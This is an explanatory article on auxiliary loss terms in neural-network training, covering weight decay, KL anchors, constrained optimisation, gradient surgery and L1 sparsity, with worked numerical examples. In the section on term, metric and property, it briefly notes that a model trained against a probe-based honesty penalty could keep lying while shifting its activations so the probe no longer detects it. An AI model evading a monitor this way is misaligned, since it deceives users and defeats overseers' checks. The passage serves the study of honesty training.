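# Auxiliary loss terms for sparsity, interpretability and honesty

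## What an auxiliary loss term is

An auxiliary loss term is an extra quantity in the objective that a machine-learning model minimises during training. The main part of the objective measures how badly the model does its task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The auxiliary term measures something else, such as how many of the model's internal numbers are nonzero or how far its stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. Developers use these terms to make models sparse (with most of those internal numbers at zero), easier to interpret, or more honest. Statisticians have used the same technique for decades to keep their models from fitting noise.

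### Training loss and the combined objective

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, computes intermediate numbers, called activations, and produces an output. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training loss measures the quality of these outputs as a single number. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

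Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight. It then moves each weight a little way against its slope:

new w = old w − η × (slope of L at w)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Only the loss enters this calculation. If two settings of the weights give the same loss, the loss gives no reason to move from one to the other, even if people would find one far easier to understand.

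An auxiliary term supplies the missing slope. The combined objective is

L = L_task + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

where each Lᵢ is an auxiliary term and λᵢ is the weight of that term, a different thing from the model's own weights. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so every training step adds the pull of each term to the pull of the task, and doubling λ doubles the pull of its term. Too small a λ leaves a term idle and too large a one swamps the task.

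*Regularization for Deep Learning* (Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers, 2017) splits the loss in much the same way, into an error function that compares outputs with correct answers and a regularisation term that may depend on anything except the correct answers. This definition of a regularisation term excludes many honesty terms, because they need labels for which answers were true. The wider definition of an auxiliary loss term, as any quantity added to the main loss, includes them.

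### One weight, worked in full

Take a model with a single weight w and a task whose loss is (w − 1)². The task alone has a perfect solution, w = 1, with a loss of zero. Now add a penalty on the size of the weight:

L(w) = (w − 1)² + λw²

The slope of L, 2(w − 1) + 2λw, is zero at the minimum, so w = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, w = 0.8. The task loss there is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16, for a total of 0.20. At w = 1, the task loss would be zero and the penalty 0.25, for a total of 0.25. Minimising the sum therefore increases the task loss by 0.04 to reduce the penalty by 0.09, even though w = 1 solves the task perfectly.

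Longer training does not move w past 0.8. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 0.2, then 0.35, then 0.46, closing a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.8 at each step. Apte (2026) proves the general case in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*. For a task loss of (a/2)(w − c)² and a constant decay of strength d, gradient descent converges to ac/(a + d) from every starting point, provided the steps are small enough and do not shrink too fast. Setting a = 2, c = 1 and d = 2λ recovers 1/(1 + λ).

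The remaining task loss is (λ/(1 + λ))², which is roughly λ² when λ is small. It is about 0.0001 at λ = 0.01 and 0.25 at λ = 1. As λ grows from zero, the solution w falls continuously from 1 towards 0. These values form the Pareto frontier of the problem, the set of outcomes in which neither goal can improve without the other getting worse. The setting w = 1.2 is not on the frontier because w = 0.8 has the same task loss, 0.04, and a smaller w², 0.64 instead of 1.44.

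The capability cost of a term is the task performance a model loses compared with one trained on the same data and compute without the term. In the example it is 0.04. Work on the oldest of these terms showed that it can be zero or negative in real networks.

### From weight decay to auxiliary tasks

The penalty in the example is the one statisticians use in ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to data and penalises the squares of its coefficients. The lasso, which dates from 1996, penalises absolute values instead and sets some coefficients to exactly zero. In neural networks, the squared penalty is called weight decay. *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting* (Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, 1990) added a related penalty on complexity to a network's training loss and used the network to forecast sunspots and currency exchange rates. *A Simple Weight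 Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) explained why such penalties help.

Krogh and Hertz show that a linear network with too few training examples has many weight settings with zero training error. Even a vanishingly small decay selects the smallest of these settings, which is on average the best one for unseen data, without raising training error. If the training answers contain random mistakes, a larger decay also helps, because it keeps the network from fitting some of them. Krogh and Hertz then trained a network of about 8,400 weights to pronounce English words. A λ of 0.00008 clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 unseen words, and lowered the rate of wrong sounds by a smaller proportion. An auxiliary term can therefore improve a model even when it keeps training loss above its minimum.

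Deep learning extended the idea from penalties to extra tasks. Multi-task learning, which goes back to the 1990s, trains one network on several tasks at once. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes auxiliary learning as the special case in which one task matters and the others support it. According to *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018), the extra tasks narrow the range of acceptable network weights, and each loss needs its own weighting factor because the losses behave differently.

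*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known example. Besides playing a game for points, its agent learned to change the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible and to predict the next reward. Each extra loss had its own λ in one combined objective. The agent never used its pixel-changing skill in play. The extra tasks only shaped the layers that all the tasks shared. On a set of 3D mazes, the agent averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the same kind of agent without the extra tasks.

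In all of this work, the added term was meant to improve the main task. A term for interpretability or honesty promotes a property that the task may not need, so its developers cannot count on it to improve task performance.

Even the benefit of weight decay is no longer settled. Apte argues that today's training sets are so large that overfitting is unlikely, and that the main benefits of decay are now steadier training and a lower final loss. The method has also changed, because AdamW, a common algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates, shrinks the weights in a separate step, which is not equivalent to adding a squared penalty to the loss. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models of 1 billion parameters, trained in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, got no benefit from decay and converged faster without it. But Han, Bordt and colleagues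 (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger decay in the first phase of training produced models that gained more from later fine-tuning. Anyone who measured only the loss at the end of the first phase would have missed this benefit, and the same could happen with other terms.

### What a term can act on

| The term acts on | Example | What is needed to compute it |
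|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Sum of the squared weights | The weights alone |
| Activations | Sum of the absolute activations in a layer | The weights and an input |
| Output probabilities | Distance from another model's probabilities | An input and both models' outputs |
| Reward | A deduction for confident wrong answers | A sampled answer and a grader |

L1 is the sum of absolute values, and L0 is the number of nonzero entries. L0 is closer to what people mean by sparsity, but it provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. For example, moving a weight from 0.30 to 0.29 doesn't change the count.

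Loss terms on activations often rely on a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. The property can be as mundane as the number of lines in a piece of code, an example given in *LPASS* (2025). An ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged, but when its output is part of the loss, training changes the activations that the probe takes as input.

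For output probabilities the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same set of tokens,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

A KL anchor penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the same model before the current round of training. It measures the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. The value depends on the order in which the distributions are compared. If p is an even split between two tokens and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(p‖q) is 0.51, while KL(q‖p) is 0.37.

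The categories can overlap. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) writes the reinforcement learning objective as reward minus β times a KL anchor. This combines the reward with a term on output probabilities, and β plays the role of λ. The paper sets β to zero in its experiments, which removes the anchor.

### Why a loss gives more direction than a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or a series of moves, a grader scores it, and training raises the probability of whatever scored well. The grader may be a person, a software test or another model, and usually nobody can compute the slope of its score. In the earlier one-weight model, the task loss at w = 0.5 is 0.25 and its slope is −1, so w should rise. With only the score of 0.25, we would have to try other values of w to find out whether it should rise or fall. This is much harder in a large model, which has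 billions of weights to adjust at once.

The standard way round the problem uses the one part that does have a slope, the model's own probabilities. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, survey methods that work even when the grader is a black box. The one behind most reinforcement learning of language models rests on an identity:

slope of E[f(Z)] = E[f(Z) × slope of log p(Z)]

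where Z is a sampled output, f(Z) its score, p(Z) its probability under the model, and E the average over samples. The program samples some outputs, multiplies each score by the slope of that output's log-probability, and averages. The result is right on average, but *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) warns that it can have high variance. Noisy estimates call for smaller steps, and so for more of them.

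A single score also doesn't show which part of an answer earned it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess only from the results of games, without being told which moves mattered. *LoRA Without Regret*, also from Thinking Machines, estimates that supervised training provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning provides about one bit per answer. For answers thousands of tokens long, the difference per token is around a thousandfold.

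That figure is probably too large. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that many positions in a text can produce nearly the same weight update, so a count of tokens overstates how much the model learns from them. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning works so much better than you would expect from this calculation.

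Compute measurements do support this, though. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. Using token-by-token grades from a stronger model instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Part of that advantage must come from information in the stronger model that a simple right-or-wrong grader lacks.

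### Methods that are not auxiliary terms

An architectural limit builds a property into the network. A layer with only a few units, for example, forces the network to compress its input, whatever the loss. A penalty only adds to the loss when the network doesn't compress, so training will still leave the input uncompressed wherever that lowers L_task by more than the penalty adds. Changing the training data alters the examples used to compute L_task and adds no term to the formula. These distinctions are not always sharp. Kukačka and colleagues note that adding a little random noise to the inputs has approximately the same effect as penalising outputs that change steeply with the input.

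Developers can also replace the main loss outright. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, did so. In a standard network each possible answer has a weight vector, and the network scores the answer by the inner product of that vector with its own last internal vector. The probability of the right answer reaches 1 only as the scores grow without limit. Harmonic loss uses the distance dᵢ between the two vectors instead:

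pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ)

The developer chooses the exponent n, and the loss is still minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. The loss falls to zero when the right answer's vector equals the internal vector, so each weight vector settles at the centre of its class. The formula has no second quantity and no λ.

One-layer networks for recognising handwritten digits scored 92.50% with cross-entropy and 92.49% with harmonic loss, and the harmonic weights looked like pictures of the digits. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the final validation loss was 3.146 for harmonic loss and 3.159 for cross-entropy. The harmonic run used a learning rate ten times higher, so this small difference is weak evidence that harmonic loss itself is better. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) later tried other distances,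 again only in the final layer, and found that cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores lengths, consistently improved accuracy on image tasks.

### Term, metric and property

To judge the interpretability of their GPT-2, Baek and colleagues took word pairs such as jump–jumped and fasten–fastened, projected the model's vectors for the four words onto a plane, and measured how far the points were from forming a parallelogram. Harmonic loss did better on all twelve sets of pairs. Miller-Golub and colleagues instead measured the share of the variation in a model's internal vectors that a few directions capture. Both measures are reasonable, but neither establishes that a doctor or a bank clerk could find out why the model gave a particular answer, which is the kind of use both papers give as their motive.

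Auxiliary terms have the same gaps between the term that training minimises, the metric that researchers report and the property they want. Nobody has a formula for "understandable" or "honest", so the term has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property. For sparsity, the term might be the L1 sum of a layer's activations, the metric might be the L0 count, and the property might be that a person can understand the few units still active. Training can shrink every activation without bringing any to zero, and a network with few active units can still be impossible to understand.

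The gaps between the term, the metric and the property are wider for honesty. The term might penalise activations that a probe classifies as dishonest, while the metric counts false statements on a test. The property is that the model does not contradict what it represents as true. An honest model with mistaken beliefs can therefore do badly on the test, and a model can satisfy the term while still lying if its activations have shifted so that the probe no longer detects the dishonesty.

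## Setting the weight of a term and protecting the main task

Most developers choose the weight of a term before training and keep it fixed. In the one-weight example, the formula 1/(1 + λ) gives the result for any λ. Neural networks have no such formula, so developers usually have to train a model with a given λ to find out what effect that value has.

### What a fixed weight controls

The weight of a term multiplies its gradient, so the term's influence depends on both the weight and the size of the gradient. The size of the loss is a poor guide to the size of its gradient, because adding 100 to a loss makes it larger without changing its gradient. In *D2ML* (2026), which trained one model on data from three stages of drug screening, one stage made up 82.2% of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient lengths in the layers that all the stages shared.

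A term's influence also depends on how many batches include it. *WePM* (2026) writes a task's contribution to an update as the product of its number of batches, its weight and its average gradient. Computing a term on twice as many batches therefore has the same effect as doubling λ.

Long outputs can also inflate a gradient. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a model that answers questions about images and also generates them. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the gradient for generating images was about 14 times as large as the gradient for answering questions, mainly because an image takes 576 tokens and an answer only 30 to 100. With equal weights, question answering supplied about 7% of the combined gradient. For all these reasons, a λ that works in one project may work poorly in another.

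### Sweeps and the frontier

Developers usually choose λ with a sweep. They train one model for each of several values, often spaced by factors of ten, and plot each model's task loss against its penalty. The models that no other model beats on both measures are an estimate of the Pareto frontier, and developers pick one of them.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues ran such a sweep on models that translate English into both French and Chinese (*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, 2022). They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which on average is the same as varying the weight of the French loss. The results formed a clear frontier, along which better French came with worse Chinese.

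Sweeps take a lot of compute because every point is a full training run. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of a network that must have at most half its parameters nonzero. Two starting values of the penalty coefficient left 25% and 85% of the parameters nonzero. Getting within a percentage point of the target took five more runs, each halving the remaining interval.

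### Compromises that no weight selects

A sweep can also miss good models altogether. Suppose that training could produce any of these three:

| Model | Task loss | Penalty | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three are on the frontier, since neither A nor C beats B on both counts. But no λ gives B the lowest total. Its total is 0.6 + 0.6λ, which is below A's total of λ only if λ is more than 1.5, and below C's total of 1 only if λ is less than about 0.67. A sweep would jump from A to C at λ = 1, so the developer would never find B.

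The rule "penalty at most 0.7" selects B at once. It excludes A, and B has a lower task loss than C.

On a plot of penalty against task loss, B lies farther from the origin than the straight line from A to C. Minimising a weighted sum can only find points where the frontier bulges towards the origin. If all the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), the frontier has no dents and each point on it can be found with some λ. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Ramirez and colleagues give an example where no coefficient gives the right answer. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x no larger than some ε below 1, so the right answer is x = arcsin ε. The penalised loss, cos x + c sin x, has its minimum at x = π/2 for every c below 1 and at x = 0 for every c above 1.

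Hu, Xian and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) that the same thing can happen in linear networks that share a layer between several tasks. If the shared layer is wide enough to fit every task, the frontier shrinks to a single point, which any weights will reach. If the layer is too narrow, the tasks have to share limited capacity, and the points that weighted sums miss tend to be the balanced ones. The narrow case matters for auxiliary terms because developers mostly worry about losing capability when a model has no spare capacity.

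Hu and colleagues propose choosing at random between models as one remedy. Serving A to half the users and C to the other half gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both counts. This is fine when only the average matters, but if the penalty measures dishonesty, half the users get the dishonest model.

Another remedy is to change how the terms combine. Tchebycheff scalarisation minimises the largest weighted distance between any term and its ideal value. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) gives the formula. With (0, 0) as the ideal point and both weights at 1, the largest distance is 1 for A and C and 0.6 for B, so B wins. The developer still has to choose the weights.

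### Constrained training

Constrained training makes the rule part of the training problem. The developer sets a target ε for the penalty g, and training minimises the task loss f subject to g ≤ ε. To do this with gradients, the training program uses the Lagrangian:

f + λ(g − ε)

Here λ is called a multiplier. It usually starts at zero and changes during training. At each step, the program measures g and updates the multiplier:

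new λ = max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

where η sets the size of the update. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the Lagrangian. While the model violates the constraint, g − ε is positive, so λ rises and the penalty pulls harder. When the penalty is below the target, λ falls and the task regains influence. The max keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the model for a larger penalty.

In the one-weight example, suppose the penalty's target is w² ≤ 0.64, η is 0.5, and w settles fully after each change of λ. At λ = 0, w is 1, so w² exceeds the target by 0.36 and λ rises to 0.18. Then w settles at 0.85 and λ rises to 0.22, after which w settles at 0.82 and λ rises to 0.24. The process converges to w = 0.8 and λ = 0.25, the same penalty weight as in the earlier calculation, but found without guessing.

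This simple procedure fails on A, B and C. While λ is below 1, A has the lowest total loss but violates the constraint, so λ rises. Once λ is above 1, C has the lowest total loss and more than satisfies the constraint, so λ falls again. The model swings between A and C and never settles on B. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain procedure does not converge on their cosine problem either. It converges to the right answer once they damp the multiplier updates, and they note that this is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the square of the violation. In our example, A exceeds the limit of 0.7 by 0.3, so a squared penalty with coefficient c adds 0.09c to A's loss and nothing to B's or C's. With any c above about 6.7, B has the lowest total.

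Ramirez and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. This is evidence that constraints are easier to tune, though the researchers concede that a finer sweep might find a penalty coefficient that works. The constrained approach added about 5% overhead per run in this experiment and under 2% in a sparsity experiment.

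Their other argument is that stated targets make developers more accountable. An outsider can check a stated target and see when it is relaxed. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. This argument seems right to the extent that a developer can state a meaningful target. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and proxies with no clear threshold, and many interpretability terms are of this kind. A model that meets its target on the training data may also miss it on new data, though penalties have the same weakness.

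A constraint can also go on the main task. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, did this with an algorithm called GECO. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from the code. Its loss has a reconstruction error and a KL term, which keeps the codes close to a fixed distribution and so limits how much information they carry. GECO sets a limit on the reconstruction error and minimises the KL term within that limit. It updates the multiplier by multiplication:

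new λ = λ × exp(η × C)

where C is the amount by which the error exceeds the limit, averaged over recent batches to reduce noise. In a typical run, the model first reaches the required reconstruction quality and then improves its compression while keeping that quality.

Rezende and Viola trained an ordinary VAE on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then used that model's reconstruction error as the limit for GECO. GECO matched the error with a smaller KL term. This is the comparison to look for with any auxiliary term, because it measures how much of the other property each method delivers at equal task performance.

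Several recent methods do the same for language models. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning on the condition that its accuracy stays within a tolerance of a reference model's. *LACONIC* (2026) instead maximises reward within a budget for average answer length, so it sets no minimum for capability. *LWGR* (2026) uses a multiplier to keep a recommendation model from performing worse than its reference. The same method can hold a language model's loss at a target while a penalty makes its attention sparse.

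A constraint on an average still allows bad individual cases. For example, answers can average 500 tokens even if a few run to 10,000. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives each training example its own constraint and multiplier, so hard examples get more weight and easy ones get less.

### Conflicting gradients and gradient surgery

λ changes only the length of a term's gradient, while gradient surgery also changes its direction. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which means that a small gradient descent step on one loss raises the other.

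Suppose a model has two weights, the task's gradient is (1, 0), and the auxiliary term's gradient, already multiplied by λ, is (−1, 1). The gradients conflict because their inner product, −1, is negative. Their sum is (0, 1), so a step against it lowers the auxiliary loss but not the task loss.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

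new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

In the example, the task's gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the auxiliary gradient becomes (0, 1), for a sum of (0.5, 1.5). A small step against this sum lowers both losses. If the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them unchanged.

A developer who cares more about the task can alter only the auxiliary gradient. The sum is then (1, 1), which lowers the task loss exactly as fast as training on the task alone and leaves the auxiliary loss unchanged. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) uses this one-sided version to make a language model forget selected material, altering the gradient for forgetting wherever it opposes the gradient for keeping everything else. The protection holds only for small steps and for the examples in the current batch.

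Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble when they also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high, meaning that the slopes change quickly along the step. The longer gradient then dominates, and the step helps its task less and hurts the other task more than the slopes predict. They do not claim that conflict is harmful in itself, since adding the gradients is the correct way to lower the total loss when the steps are small enough.

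PCGrad can also make the choice of λ irrelevant. In the one-weight example, the task pulls w up and the penalty pulls it down everywhere between 0 and 1. Because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad removes both and training stops. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, training would stop at w = 0.2 after one step, whatever the value of λ. Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex losses PCGrad reaches either the optimum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They argue that noise in real batches makes exact opposition unlikely. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to predict where it will end up.

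### Tuned weights against specialised methods

PCGrad is one of many methods that rescale or redirect gradients during training. The inventors of these methods usually report gains over a weighted sum of the losses, but two large comparisons in 2022 found little or no advantage.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares several specialised methods, including PCGrad, with a plain sum of the losses on image classification and reinforcement learning. None consistently beat the plain sum when it was trained with the usual protections against overfitting, such as weight decay and early stopping. In translation, Xin and colleagues found that the specialised methods reached the same trade-off frontier between tasks as a sweep of fixed weights. For translation from English into French and Romanian, with far fewer Romanian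 examples, a fixed mix of about 30 to 70 did better on unseen text than any specialised method.

The two groups explain this differently. Kurin and colleagues suspect that the specialised methods act as regularisers, while Xin and colleagues think the methods reach different points on the same trade-off frontier and look better only against poorly tuned baselines. Either way, a developer could get the same benefit with less computation. Methods that need a separate gradient for each task cut Xin and colleagues' training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Using that time to train a deeper model with fixed task weights improved every trade-off between the languages.

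Later tests mostly agree. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed weights with ten specialised methods on two driving datasets and one indoor dataset. The table gives the average drop in performance compared with training a separate model for each task, so lower is better and a negative number is a gain.

| Method | NuScenes (driving) | CityScapes (driving) | NYUv2 (indoor) |
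|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14% | 10.62% | 0.97% |
| PCGrad | 4.41% | 10.07% | −1.04% |
| Best of the ten specialised methods | 0.63% | −0.92% | −6.35% |
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | −0.44% | −1.42% | −6.73% |

The best fixed weighting did best on all three datasets, though finding it took 20 attempts and 20 times as much compute. A different specialised method came second each time, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use. A smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, the rule that finds B, did much worse than tuned weights on every dataset. AutoScale estimates good weights in the first fifth of a single run and keeps them fixed for the rest. Its best version overall scored −0.37%, −0.03% and −5.67%.

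The good weightings all brought the tasks' gradients to similar lengths. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports that dividing each loss by the length of its gradient gives weights very close to those from a grid search. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) proves that several specialised methods reduce to equal weights for two tasks whose gradients have the same length. Much of what these methods do may therefore be correcting scale, which a well-chosen λ can also do.

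Some evidence does favour specialised methods over weighted sums. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) reports that its method had a better average result than 12 others on one benchmark. The weighted sum among them apparently used equal weights, so we can't tell from this result how tuned weights would have done. Hu and colleagues also found that, on a real dataset, specialised methods reached balanced solutions that weighted sums did not.

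Rao and Rachuri (2026) found that the gradients of the two losses in Janus-Pro were almost exactly at right angles, so PCGrad had very little conflict to remove. Fixed weights of 0.93 and 0.07 did as well as weights that adapted during training, although none of the gains from balancing was statistically significant. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to draw coloured grids and answer questions about them. Removing all conflict between the two gradients changed the average score by 0.002, compared with a spread of 0.037 between runs that differed only in their random seed.

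These results are weaker evidence against gradient surgery than they look. Jiang and colleagues' models had at most 6.7 million parameters and very little conflict between gradients. Nearly all of this work also combines two useful tasks, whereas a penalty on something the task needs could produce much stronger conflict, as in the one-weight example. But PCGrad did not produce a good solution there either, and a developer would still have had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026), which does study losses made up of several terms, concludes that having several terms is not in itself a reason to prefer these methods. A tuned fixed weight is the sensible default, with a constraint where the model must meet a specific requirement.

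### Devices that protect the main task

Developers also use devices that limit what a term can change, whatever its weight.

A stop-gradient makes the training program treat a computed number as a constant when it calculates slopes. For example, the term (a − b)² pulls two activations together. If a = 3 and b = 1, its slope is 4 with respect to a and −4 with respect to b, so training would move both. With a stop-gradient on a, only b moves. A stop-gradient between the model and a probe lets the probe learn to read the activations without its loss term changing the model. GECO also uses a stop-gradient to keep gradients from flowing back through its running average of past errors.

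A stop-gradient on a fully protects any parameters that the term can reach only through a. But a and b often depend on the same earlier layers, and then the term still changes those layers through b, which changes a. The stop-gradient also blocks the term's benefits, since a term cannot make the model's own activations more interpretable if its gradient does not reach them.

Schedules change λ during training. A common one raises λ gradually from zero, so that the model learns the task before the penalty can interfere. Developers of VAEs did this with the KL term. *Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* (2019) describes such schedules as a response to models that score well but learn uninformative codes. Rezende and Viola complain that hand-made schedules must be retuned for each architecture and dataset, which is one reason they developed GECO.

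A schedule protects the early part of training, but the final λ sets the final trade-off. In the one-weight example, raising λ slowly from 0 to 0.25 leads to the same w = 0.8 as using 0.25 from the start. In a real network, the path training takes can determine which of many solutions it finds, so a schedule may help there. If λ returns to zero before training ends, the loss no longer rewards the added property, and further training on the task may undo it.

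A KL anchor limits changes to the model's outputs, but developers usually average it over the training prompts, so it gives little protection against large changes on rare prompts. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, the probability of one answer goes from 1% to 99%. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 4.5, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.0045. Prompts that never appear in training have no direct protection. The anchor preserves the reference model's faults along with its skills. Because it acts only on outputs, an honesty term can still change the activations that produce them.

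Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning protects the main task by continuing to train the model on that task. The best-known example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by fine-tuning its language model GPT-3 on human ratings of answers. Its objective combined the reward, a KL penalty for drifting from the model before reinforcement learning, and the ordinary next-token loss on pretraining text. Without the next-token loss, scores fell on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Adding it reversed much of the drop, though not all, and worked better than increasing the KL penalty.

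The added text protects the skills it exercises. It does less for skills a model acquired after pretraining, such as following a particular answer format, unless the mix includes examples of those too. It also takes compute and adds another weight to tune.

### Measuring the capability cost

Capability loss is measured as a difference between two models, so a badly trained baseline distorts it as much as a badly chosen λ. If the model with the term also trained on extra pretraining text, the baseline should get that text too. The two models should also get equal compute, which requires more than an equal number of steps when one model's steps take longer. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, the plain model ran at 11.5 steps per second and one specialised method at 4.8, so equal steps gave the specialised method about 2.4 times as much computing time.

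The baseline also needs its own tuning. An extra term changes the size of the gradients, so the best learning rate with the term may not be the best without it. Xin and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting the starting point of this coarse grid changed the best result 6 to 7 times as much as changing the random seed. A developer who tunes the new model carefully but reuses an old learning rate for the baseline can therefore miss a drop in main-task performance caused by the term. Tuning only the baseline carefully can make the term appear to cause a drop when it doesn't.

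Several seeds are still necessary, because a single pair of runs cannot distinguish a small drop in performance from chance. Suppose five runs with an auxiliary term average 0.4 points lower than five without it, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is about 0.32, so a gap of 0.4 could easily be chance. Testing many methods makes false findings more likely. Rao and Rachuri's largest improvement had a p-value of 0.005, but it was not significant after correction for the 27 comparisons they made.

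Loss is useful for comparing models, but it can mislead. Across Jiang and colleagues' 63 training runs, the final loss had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the average score on the two tasks, where −1 would be a perfect match. Even so, in 90 of the 1,953 pairs, the model with the lower loss did worse on one task and no better on the other. The loss a quarter of the way through training had a correlation of only −0.42. Benchmarks catch some of these errors, but they can also mislead. Rao and Rachuri traced 42% of their best gain in question answering to longer answers.

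Averages over benchmarks can also hide drops on individual tasks, which matter more than the average for a model that must keep all its abilities. In Yang and colleagues' tests on indoor scenes, equal weights produced an average drop of only 0.97%, because better depth estimates made up for much worse estimates of surface orientation. When they added up only the drops, the total was 18.9%. By that measure, a specialised method called FairGrad had a total drop of 1.0%, compared with 3.3% for the best fixed weighting.

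Finally, a method is hard to judge from its harm to the main task at a single λ, because a smaller λ would have done less harm and produced less of the property. A fair comparison needs both the harm and the amount of the property at several values of λ. Xin and colleagues found that the ranking of the specialised methods changed with the importance they gave to French and Chinese, even though the methods were all on the same frontier.

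## Sparsity terms on a model's weights and activations

Setting most of a model's weights or activations to zero can reduce the computation needed to run it, because a program can skip multiplications by zero. It can also make the model easier to understand, because fewer connections remain to trace. A penalty on L0, the number of nonzero values, would target sparsity directly, but plain gradient descent cannot minimise it, so developers use L1 penalties, random gates or hard limits instead.

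### Why L1 produces zeros

The L0 count doesn't change when a weight shrinks slightly, so gradient descent can't use it to choose which weights to remove. Trying every subset is impractical, since even 100 weights have more than 10³⁰ subsets.

The L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values, has a slope of 1 for every positive value and −1 for every negative one. It therefore pushes small values toward zero as strongly as large ones, whereas a squared penalty pushes less as a value approaches zero.

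Suppose the task alone would set an activation a to the value z, and the combined loss is

0.5(a − z)² + λ|a|

For positive a, the slope is a − z + λ, which is zero at a = z − λ. This solution is valid only if z is greater than λ, since otherwise a would not be positive. For negative a, the same steps give a = z + λ, which is valid if z is less than −λ. If z lies between −λ and λ, the loss rises in both directions from a = 0, so the minimum is exactly zero. One formula, called soft thresholding, covers every case:

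a = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0)

With λ = 0.2, the L1 penalty sets the smaller activation, z = 0.15, to 0, but it also shrinks the larger one, z = 1, to 0.8.

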